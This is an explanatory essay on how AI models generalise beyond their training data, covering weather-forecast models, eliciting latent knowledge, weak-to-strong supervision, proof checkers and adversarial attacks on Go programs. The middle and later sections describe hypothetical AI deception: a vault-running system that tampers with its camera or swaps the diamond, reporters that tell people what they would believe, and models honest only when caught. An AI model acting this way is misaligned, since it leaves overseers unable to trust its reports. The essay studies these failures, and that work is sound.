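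Removing the strong storms discarded a quarter of the data, but removing a random quarter did not make the model's forecasts worse, so having less data did not cause the failure. The model could not extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to predict how a Category 5 storm would develop. When Sun and colleagues started a forecast with a storm that was already very strong, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in its training data.

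In 2023, the winds of Hurricane Lee increased by 85 mph in a day. In almost all of the 255 forecasts from models trained on the full data, Lee reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and never reached Category 5. A forecaster relying on those models would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the output would have revealed the mistake. The usual scores would not have revealed it either, because these models predicted global weather, weaker storms and storm paths about as well as the others. A random test set wouldn't help, because a random split can put similarly extreme storms in both the training and the test data, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out.

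The reduced training data still contained many pressures below 988 hPa, the cut-off for removal, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms did not help, because wind and pressure are related differently in them than in tropical cyclones. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while a tropical cyclone is driven by heat released when rising moist air condenses. Strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped because their physics is the same. The model trained without strong Pacific storms forecast 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms about as well as the model trained on all the data.

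### Dubai's rain came from elsewhere

The same group found a real example of this transfer in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 and caused about $3 billion in insured losses. Rainfall there, averaged over an area 100 km across, reached 60 mm in 12 hours. The most in any 12 hours of the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

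GraphCast may have learned to make these forecasts from storms elsewhere, rather than by extrapolating from weaker storms over Dubai. Its training data contained many similar storms in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. To test this, the researchers trained it further on altered data, in which they capped the rain from such storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and left Dubai's own records unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

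This is good evidence that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. Capping the rain falsely taught GraphCast that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 mm, and even a model that can extrapolate might have learned that rule. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because it removed strong storms without replacing them with wrong values.

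Training on examples of heavy rain doesn't guarantee good forecasts of it, either. Sun and colleagues looked at five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One reason is that a model is penalized twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once where it predicted rain that didn't fall and again where it missed rain that did. It can reduce this penalty by spreading the rain over a wider area. Collecting data on more storms would not remove that incentive, though using a different loss function might.

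### Can AI models forecast records?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, a forecast that the European weather centre ECMWF calculates from the equations of physics. The comparison covered every heat, cold and wind record over a whole year. A record was any value beyond those in the 1979 to 2017 data for the same place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each point on the map separately.

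The AI models generally did better than HRES on ordinary weather but worse on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The further a heat record exceeded the previous one, the more the AI models underestimated it, as though their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models could not extrapolate.

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, challenged that conclusion. Those AI models train to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does so is an average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of 34°C and a 20% chance of 40°C, the best single forecast by this measure is:

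0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 40 = 35.2°C

If the old record is 38°C, this forecast will never predict a new one, even if the model's estimate of a 20% chance is exactly right. HRES simulates a single future, so it will sometimes predict 40°C. Averaging could therefore produce a shortfall that grows with the size of the record, without any failure to extrapolate.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible futures. They tested two AI models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's probabilities for record heat had 24% less error than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's had 21% less. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for FGN. In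 London on 19 July 2022, for example, all the physics forecasts made three and a half days earlier were too cool.

Part of the physics ensemble's problem was that its forecasts were too similar to one another. A standard statistical correction cut the share of records it missed entirely to 9–16%, as low as FGN's. But the corrected probabilities improved on the raw ensemble's by only 14% and were still less accurate than FGN's.

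Wessel and colleagues show that AI models can forecast record heat well, at least in the year they tested. But a record for Siberia in March may be an ordinary temperature elsewhere, so the models may have learned from other places, as in Dubai. The study therefore doesn't show that they can handle heat beyond anything in their training data. Averaging doesn't explain the cyclone result, because that experiment compared versions of the same model, all trained to predict averages, and only those trained without strong storms from any region failed so badly.

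Cyclone winds remain a weakness even for the newer models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN forecast storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. However, both FGN and GenCast tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer.

The training data is a likely cause, since ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the two models still predicted storms about as strong as those in ERA5, even after further training on more accurate data. The models had examples of strong storms, but the recorded winds were too low, and people could supply better records. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database and general weather data. It predicts storm strength better than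 specialised regional models, even though it works from a coarser picture of the atmosphere. Google DeepMind has made the model's forecasts public since June 2025.

### Storms that never happened

Forecasting a storm stronger than any on record falls between the failures that people can fix by collecting data and those they can't. No one can stage such a storm or demonstrate the right forecast from experience. But scientists know the equations that govern air, heat and moisture, and these hold for record storms as well as ordinary ones. By solving them, a computer can simulate both the storm and the weather that follows, which is the correct forecast. Driving simulators can't do the same for human behavior, because no equation determines what a cyclist will do next.

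Since reweighting can't supply missing storms, Sun and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper that researchers add simulated ones to the training set. Running a physics model for longer would be a slow way to get them, because it would mostly simulate ordinary weather. They instead suggest running many simulations at once, dropping those heading for ordinary weather and making slightly altered copies of those that might become extreme. A fast AI model could help guess which simulations are worth continuing, while the physics model produces the simulated storms.

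Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from a real storm and search for small changes that would have made it extreme. Their weather model lets them calculate how each change in the starting conditions affects the outcome, so they can adjust those conditions step by step towards the outcome they want, much as training adjusts a neural network. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but after small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated Fiona turned west like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. The method produced similar results for four other hurricanes, and they suggest using such storms as training data.

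Physics models already supply training data for storms within the known range. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) uses them to generate detailed examples because observations don't capture the full structure of cyclones as they develop. Training on storms beyond the known range is harder. Sun and colleagues warn that nobody yet knows how to place an artificial storm in a realistic global weather pattern without causing physically impossible forecasts.

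The simulations may also be wrong. They divide the atmosphere into a grid and approximate anything smaller than a grid cell, including much of what happens in a storm's core. If these approximations fail in the strongest storms, an AI model trained on the simulations will learn the same errors, and forecasters won't be able to check its predictions against a real storm of that strength until one occurs.

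## Do models trained where people can check answers behave well where people cannot?

A forecaster who can't check a model's prediction of a record storm in advance can wait to see what happens, but waiting is a poor way to find out whether a plan too complex for anyone to judge is safe. People can train a model on questions whose answers they can check and then rely on it for questions whose answers they can't, but this works only if the model has learned to say what is true rather than what a person would believe.

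### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. No person knows how to work all its machinery, so an AI system runs it in three steps:

1. A prediction model takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in the predicted video, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
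3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one that it predicts people will rate highly.

Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people rely on the predicted video. The search might then pick a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake, or one that makes the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted video would look perfect in either case, but the model could reliably predict it only if its internal calculations took account of the swap or the tampering. If people could extract that information, they could reject the plan without understanding the rest of it.

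The simplest approach is to train an extra part of the model, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People label only cases they fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would get all these questions right: a "direct translator", which puts the model's own information about the diamond into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person watching the video would conclude. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people need a reporter.

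Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, because the model has already worked out what happened and only has to express it. But they want a method that works in the worst case, so they look for any believable situation in which training would produce the human simulator.

In one such situation, the human simulator is the simpler of the two. ARC, the research organisation that published the report, uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. The model tracks every cell. The people in this imaginary world see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. To report on an object, the direct translator needs its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the object's size.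 The human simulator needs only the rules people use to reason about objects, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a learning method that favours simple rules could therefore produce the human simulator. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### Can better labels separate the two reporters?

In one proposal from the report, a person operates the vault, tries to fool the other people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gives the wrong answer, so training corrects it.

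But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses gives the right answer, so training doesn't correct it. It will still fail if the AI system later exploits a flaw in the electronics that depends on physics no person understands. Labels from a well-informed person can rule out a reporter that simulates a careless observer, but not one that simulates the best possible human observer. Christiano and colleagues argue that giving the labellers AI assistants would raise this limit without removing it.

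All of this assumes the labels are correct. Suppose instead that one label in a thousand is wrong because of a mistake people predictably make. Among a million training questions, the direct translator contradicts about 1,000 labels and the human simulator contradicts none, so training on these labels favours the human simulator. Random errors do less harm because they have no pattern a model could learn.

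The report suggests several ways to limit the harm from wrong labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is clearly better, and they could recheck the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour. Needing fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would probably mean no errors among them at all. Christiano and colleagues consider wrong labels the more fixable problem, but even perfect labels would leave the choice between the two reporters to the model's inductive bias.

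### Hiding answers that exist

Researchers cannot score a model on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions with known answers as stand-ins. They hide those answers during training, or replace them with worse ones, and then score the model against the correct ones.

Cotra had proposed a test of this kind earlier in 2021. She suggested choosing a task such as giving medical advice, where a language model may already know more than the people training it, and working out how to get the model's best advice. Non-experts would train the model, and experts who had not taken part in the training would judge the result. Researchers call this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman" and saw the work as practice for supervising models that surpass people at almost everything. She left out games such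 as Go because a program can work out who has won, so nobody has to judge whether the model did well.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a large set of stand-ins for reward models, which developers use to score a language model's responses during training. A fault in the reward model can therefore become a fault in the language model. In their tests, a reward model picks the better of two responses to an instruction, so guessing is right half the time.

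The researchers began with LLaMA-30B, a language model pretrained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on one kind of instruction and tested it on another, repeating this for 69 pairs. The results were often impressive when the two kinds differed greatly but only on the surface. After fine-tuning on Python programming alone, the model answered 84% of questions about American history correctly, which is 87% of the accuracy it reached when fine-tuned on history itself.

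Other tests checked whether the reward model favoured responses that followed instructions or applied some other rule that usually leads to the same choice. One test asked for the name of an animal that barks and said not to write in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the reward model often favoured the disobedient response in tests like this. It also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions. When an instruction asked for a wrong answer, the model favoured the right one. Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest tests and tried seven training methods on them. Even the best method did no better than guessing, or barely better, on six of them.

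A comparison with an even simpler rule, which always picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability, suggests what went wrong. Across all the tests, the fine-tuned reward model agreed with this rule 70% of the time but chose correctly only 66% of the time. Its choices therefore matched what was probable in ordinary text slightly better than they matched the instructions. The researchers suspect that a model learns features more readily during fine-tuning if they were common in its pretraining text, but their evidence is weak.

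Larger models did better when the instructions merely looked different, but on average they did no better on tests designed to expose a wrong rule. A company that ran only the first kind of test would see steady progress and miss the problem.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In Clymer and colleagues' tests, the training labels were mostly right. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when the labeller makes many mistakes. Working at OpenAI, they put small models in the place of human supervisors and larger models in the place of future systems that surpass people. Each experiment had three steps:

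1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

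Burns and colleagues use the term "weak-to-strong generalisation" for cases where a student does better than the supervisor whose labels it learned from. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers none of it.

They found it in almost every experiment, but the amount varied greatly:

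| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, with GPT-4 learning from a model at the level of GPT-2 | Typically about half |
| The same language tasks, with an added confidence term | Typically nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

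The confidence term is added to the loss function and strengthens the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. It helped most when the student was much larger than the supervisor, and slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students.

The last row matters most here because reward models predict human preferences. Extra pretraining on ChatGPT conversations, without the preference labels, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues also tried a chain of supervisors, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains the next. This helped with chess, but only a little with language tasks and not at all with preferences. They concluded that training on human judgements alone would probably work poorly for models that surpass people.

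### Why a student can beat its supervisor

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends earlier proofs that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. When error means average squared error, the reasoning is geometric, with each possible rule represented as a point and the squared distance between two points measuring how much the rules disagree.

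- T is the true rule, W is the supervisor's rule and S is the student's.
- The student can learn any rule in a certain set. T is in the set, and so is every blend of two rules in it.
- Training picks the rule in the set that is closest to W, and this is S.

Because S is the closest point, the angle at S between the directions to W and to T is at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives WT² ≥ WS² + ST², or in words:

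student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The gain depends on the student being unable to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes. If the set also contains W, the closest rule to W is W itself, so the student copies every mistake and the disagreement is zero. The human simulator is an example, because a model that uses it can predict human mistakes well enough to repeat them.

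Burns and colleagues saw signs of such copying. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against the correct answers. The 2025 theory paper also warns against training for too long on weak labels.

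More encouragingly, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although training rewarded them for repeating every one. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data.

### From easy questions to hard ones

People can often label easy cases correctly even when they can't label hard ones, so they could train only on the easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school science, university-level science and mathematics, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They measured success as follows, with every score taken on hard questions:

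share recovered = (trained on easy − no training) / (trained on hard − no training)

This formula measures the gap from the strong model's score before any fine-tuning, while Burns and colleagues measure it from the weak supervisor's score. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% before fine-tuning and 78% after, and the ceiling is 80%. The strong model has recovered 90% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure but only 60% by Hase and colleagues'. Hase and colleagues' measure is stricter whenever the strong model beats the supervisor before fine-tuning, which they found to be common.

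Even by this stricter measure, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Most of the experiments used Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta. With ten secondary-school questions and their answers in its prompt, it did as well on university questions as it did with ten university questions and their answers.

The benefit shrank as the examples got easier. Training on questions for 13- and 14-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap on university science, and training on questions for 8- and 9-year-olds recovered 57%. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on the hard examples.

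Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less hopeful conclusion. They measured difficulty by how language models had done on each question, using published results from more than 4,000 models per data set. The formula comes from educational testing:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, it is about 88%. The researchers fitted both values to the results and divided each of six data sets into ten levels of difficulty. They then fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

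Training usually helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. As the gap in difficulty grew, the benefit faded, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for example, training on the easiest level helped with other easy questions, but results worsened quickly from the middle levels up.

The two studies disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty, such as school year, were mostly poor guides to which questions are difficult for models. Many of Hase and colleagues' hard questions may have been easy for the model. That weakens their claim that models learn to solve harder problems, but it matters less for supervision. Difficulty for people determines which questions people can label, so it helps if some of the questions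 they can't label are already easy for the model.

The training methods also differed. Kordi and colleagues adjusted every value in their models, while Hase and colleagues either put examples in the prompt or adjusted only a small part of the model. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It trained models on small problems that can be drawn as graphs, with at most 14 points and connecting lines in total. Every training method except plain fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues had used, improved results on larger problems, and reinforcement learning worked best. Models had more trouble transferring a procedure to a different way of writing the problem than to larger problems written the same way.

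Easy examples still don't fully replace a varied set. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models learned mathematics from a teacher model that assessed their own answers. Models trained only on primary-school word problems or only on very hard problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture of difficulties. People can't assemble such a mixture if they can't answer the hard problems.

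### How much do a few labels have to teach?

Ten school science questions can't teach a model university physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model gained in pretraining, and that this works about equally well for easy and hard questions. The main case for optimism is that if a pretrained model already has a concept of truth or of following instructions, a few labels may be enough to pick it out, without people having to cover every situation in which it applies.

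An experiment by Burns and colleagues supports the idea. They fitted a simple linear formula to read the right answers from a large model's internal activity. On average, the formula was right 72% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. They then fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels and fitted a new formula to correct labels, which raised accuracy to 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, even though its outputs repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. However, fitting the formula still requires some correct labels.

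If a few hundred labels are enough, people can check each one carefully. A company could pay several experts to spend a day on every question, instead of paying thousands of people to spend a minute. That would leave fewer mistakes for a human simulator to learn from.

Pessimists can accept that a model has the concept and still doubt that training will select it. A model pretrained on human writing has also learned a lot about what people believe, what they approve of and how a helpful person sounds. Clymer and colleagues' reward models were trained on plenty of correct labels and still learned something other than following instructions, because several concepts fit those labels.

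Human labels are also wrong more often than the argument from ten easy questions implies. The remote worker who misjudged a school bus in Austin was labelling a familiar scene, and errors are far more frequent in specialised subjects. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that people with a physics doctorate, or studying for one, can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialised physics questions wrong.

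Many of these errors follow a pattern, which makes them easier for a model to learn. Clymer and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on human preferences, even very large ones, often ranked a long wrong answer above a short right one. If people tend to trust length, confidence or a familiar opinion, collecting more of their judgements will repeat the same bias. Burns and colleagues point out that their weak supervisors' errors are similarly hard to correct, because they depend on the question instead of occurring at random.

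### How closely do the stand-ins match the real problem?

Every score in these experiments requires an answer key. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people can almost never label reliably, however hard they try, such as unsolved scientific problems. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times while developing them, although they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell whether a method had recovered 80% of the gap or 10%.

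The models' pretraining may also have covered these tasks. Pretraining text contains many human discussions of science, ethics and chess, so a student may be reproducing good answers that people wrote. No such text exists for problems that people have never solved. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer image model that had been pretrained without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, but the task was one that people find easy.

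The small models that act as supervisors in these experiments also make different mistakes from human supervisors. Large language models learn from human writing and can predict many human errors, but their training teaches them little about the errors of small models. By the geometric argument above, a student outperforms its supervisor only when it can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. It may therefore have been easier for students in these experiments to outperform a small model than it would be for a future system to outperform a person.

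Some evidence suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones. Across Clymer and colleagues' 69 tests, the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.95 with that of a 30-billion-parameter model, where 1 is perfect. Even for a 3-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.74. But the largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest, and people can answer nearly all of the questions.

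Cotra's proposal removes one of these differences, because real people supervise the model and make human mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest a similar check on their own work, in which primary-school children label examples for the strongest models. In both cases, experts who know the answers still do the scoring. Clymer and colleagues suggest using tasks at which models already surpass people but for which a correct answer exists anyway, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the text itself supplies the answer.

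The stand-ins are therefore better for ruling methods out than for proving that they work. A method that fails even when the supervisor is a small model and the researchers know the answers has little chance with harder questions, but success may depend on advantages that the real case lacks.

The same limit applies to recent work in which AI systems do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce one known fault at a time, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. Giving them research ideas written by people did not improve their results. But existing tests could measure these faults, and the paper contrasts them with tasks where flawed human judgement would let an agent's errors go unnoticed.

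### Which dimensions should people broaden?

People could also train models on more kinds of situation, so that fewer cases are unfamiliar. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a proposal from January 2026, recommends this for high-stakes decisions. It gives the example of a neural network that learns to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five prongs will probably recognise one with four, because four lies between them. A fork with six prongs is harder, because it lies outside that range. A wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, differs from the training examples in several ways at once. A model that was trained as a chatbot and then has to make decisions about running the world is in a similar position to the network shown the wooden fork.

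The author therefore suggests generating many training scenarios around the decisions that matter most. In one, a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways almost everyone would prefer. People can say in advance what they want a model to do in many such cases, so these are data gaps. The CoinRun experiments give some reason for hope, because a few varied levels largely fixed the failure there.

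In CoinRun, however, the researchers knew they had to vary the coin's position. One commenter on the proposal had asked researchers for a couple of years how to tell which inputs lie outside a language model's training distribution, and had found no good answer. Without one, the commenter couldn't see how to identify the "relevant dimensions" that the proposal would broaden. The proposal's author replied, "I don't know, and I don't think anyone else does either".

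The commenter also worried that the space of possible situations is so large that covering even slightly more of it would spread the examples far too thinly. If situations vary along 20 independent dimensions and people double the range of each, the space becomes about a million times larger (2²⁰), so the same number of examples would be about a million times sparser. Models don't need examples spread evenly through the whole space, though, because they can combine familiar elements, as CLIP did with drawings. Broader training could work the same way if people vary the few features that matter, but they would have to know or guess what those are.

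Another commenter asked why anyone with a reliable process for generating difficult situations and good decisions wouldn't just use it to make the decisions. The author answered that training on its output would take fewer resources than running it every time, and would build good decision-making into the model instead of relying on written instructions that it might not follow. This is a fair reason to train on the output, but the process still has to get the decisions right.

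The author's example of honesty shows why the choice of dimensions matters so much. A model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to be honest only when someone can tell whether it is lying. Both rules fit every example in which the labeller can tell, however much people vary the topic, language and length of the conversation. To separate the rules, people need cases in which they know the truth but, as far as the model can tell, it could get away with a lie.

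## Can anything other than people supply the missing answers?

Catching a model that lies only when it could get away with it requires knowing the truth. When people don't have the answers, the rules of a game, a program that checks proofs, the consequences of an action or a second AI system can supply them, though each works only for some questions.

### Games and proofs

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. When a game ended, the rules determined the result, which served as a label for the positions that led to it. AlphaZero discovered strategies that no person could have demonstrated. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes them as fundamentally new and says they changed how people play.

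Mathematicians can get labels in a similar way if they write proofs in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, from noze, explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more with the help of a checker.

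In September 2026, AI agents used this kind of check on one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether the speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, proved in 88 hours that they can. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can repeat the check, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics.

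Unlike AlphaZero, these agents could draw on a great deal of human work. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. But the checker could verify the proof they needed even though no person had written it.

The same is true of a less famous set of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them, or about two. The low score reflects a limit of checkers, which can grade an attempt but can't show how to find a better one. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same grade, which gives training no basis for favoring one over another.

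### Did the proof answer the right question?

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement has been proved, but not that the statement is the one people meant. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), because they include no negative numbers. If someone overlooks this when formalizing a familiar conjecture, the resulting statement can look right but be false or trivially easy to prove.

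People therefore still have to read the statement. In the Erdős benchmark, most statements came from an existing library, and a program translated the others into Lean. According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, Bloom then checked that each machine translation matched the original problem. Some of the original problems were unclear too, and Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of them. An AI system called Aristotle once proved a version of an Erdős problem that turned out to be easier than the version in the original paper, and the harder version remained unsolved.

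The exact statement matters for Navier–Stokes as well. The official problem offers four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. OpenAI's agents proved the two in which the flow breaks down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A different proof is needed to determine whether the flow can break down without an outside force.

A mathematician can often check a short statement when checking its long proof would take months, so leaving the proof to a proof checker saves a lot of work. This helps only where people can put their question in formal terms. Nobody has a formal statement of "the diamond is still in the vault" or "this plan will leave people better off", so a proof checker can't label answers to those questions.

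### Unlimited games and a blind spot

A program that plays itself can produce as many correctly labelled games as its computing time allows. If failures came only from a shortage of data, the best Go programs should not make mistakes that a beginner could learn to avoid.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a weakness in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training an attacker solely to beat it. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds it, and KataGo doesn't recognise the danger in time. When KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, the attacker won all 1,048 games. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than it needs to outplay any human, the attacker still won 973 games out of 1,000, even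 though it loses to amateurs.

KataGo's developer added ring positions to the training games, and the old attacker then won none of 400 games against a version using 600 search steps. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against an updated KataGo using 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, training new attackers against each.

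| Defence | KataGo-style program's search steps per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with newer attacks added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped against some attackers. One attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 search steps to 4% at 4,096, but another still beat the same defence in 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, with differences in size, position or the stones inside that a human player would hardly notice.

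A likely cause of these losses is that both sides in self-play share the same weakness. Neither sets the trap, so neither learns to escape it, and the share of such positions in training stays close to zero however many games the program plays. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. Wrong labels can't explain the losses, because the rules score every finished game correctly.

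The maze experiments suggest another possible cause: ring positions made up too little of the training. These positions appeared in 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games at first, and later in a few tenths of a percent. But in the nine-round defence, 18% of the games were against an attacker, and the program still lost to new variants. Searching for an agent's worst levels corrected its goal in the mazes, but a similar search in Go stopped each attack it found and left others that still worked.

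This doesn't prove that more data would never work. Defending against any one known attack took little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might protect a program fully. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Companies that search driving simulators for failures face the same difficulty.

### Learning from what happens

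Most questions have no rulebook or proof checker, but many have consequences that people can measure. Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from those consequences. At present, an expert often judges a model's suggestion before anyone has tried it, so training can't reward a strategy that is better than the expert realises. Someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. Weather models and driving models that predict traffic already learn this way.

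Outcomes can even correct a mistake that all the experts share. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A model trained on physicists' opinions in 1880 would have learned to reproduce their error, and training it on more of those opinions would only have reinforced it.

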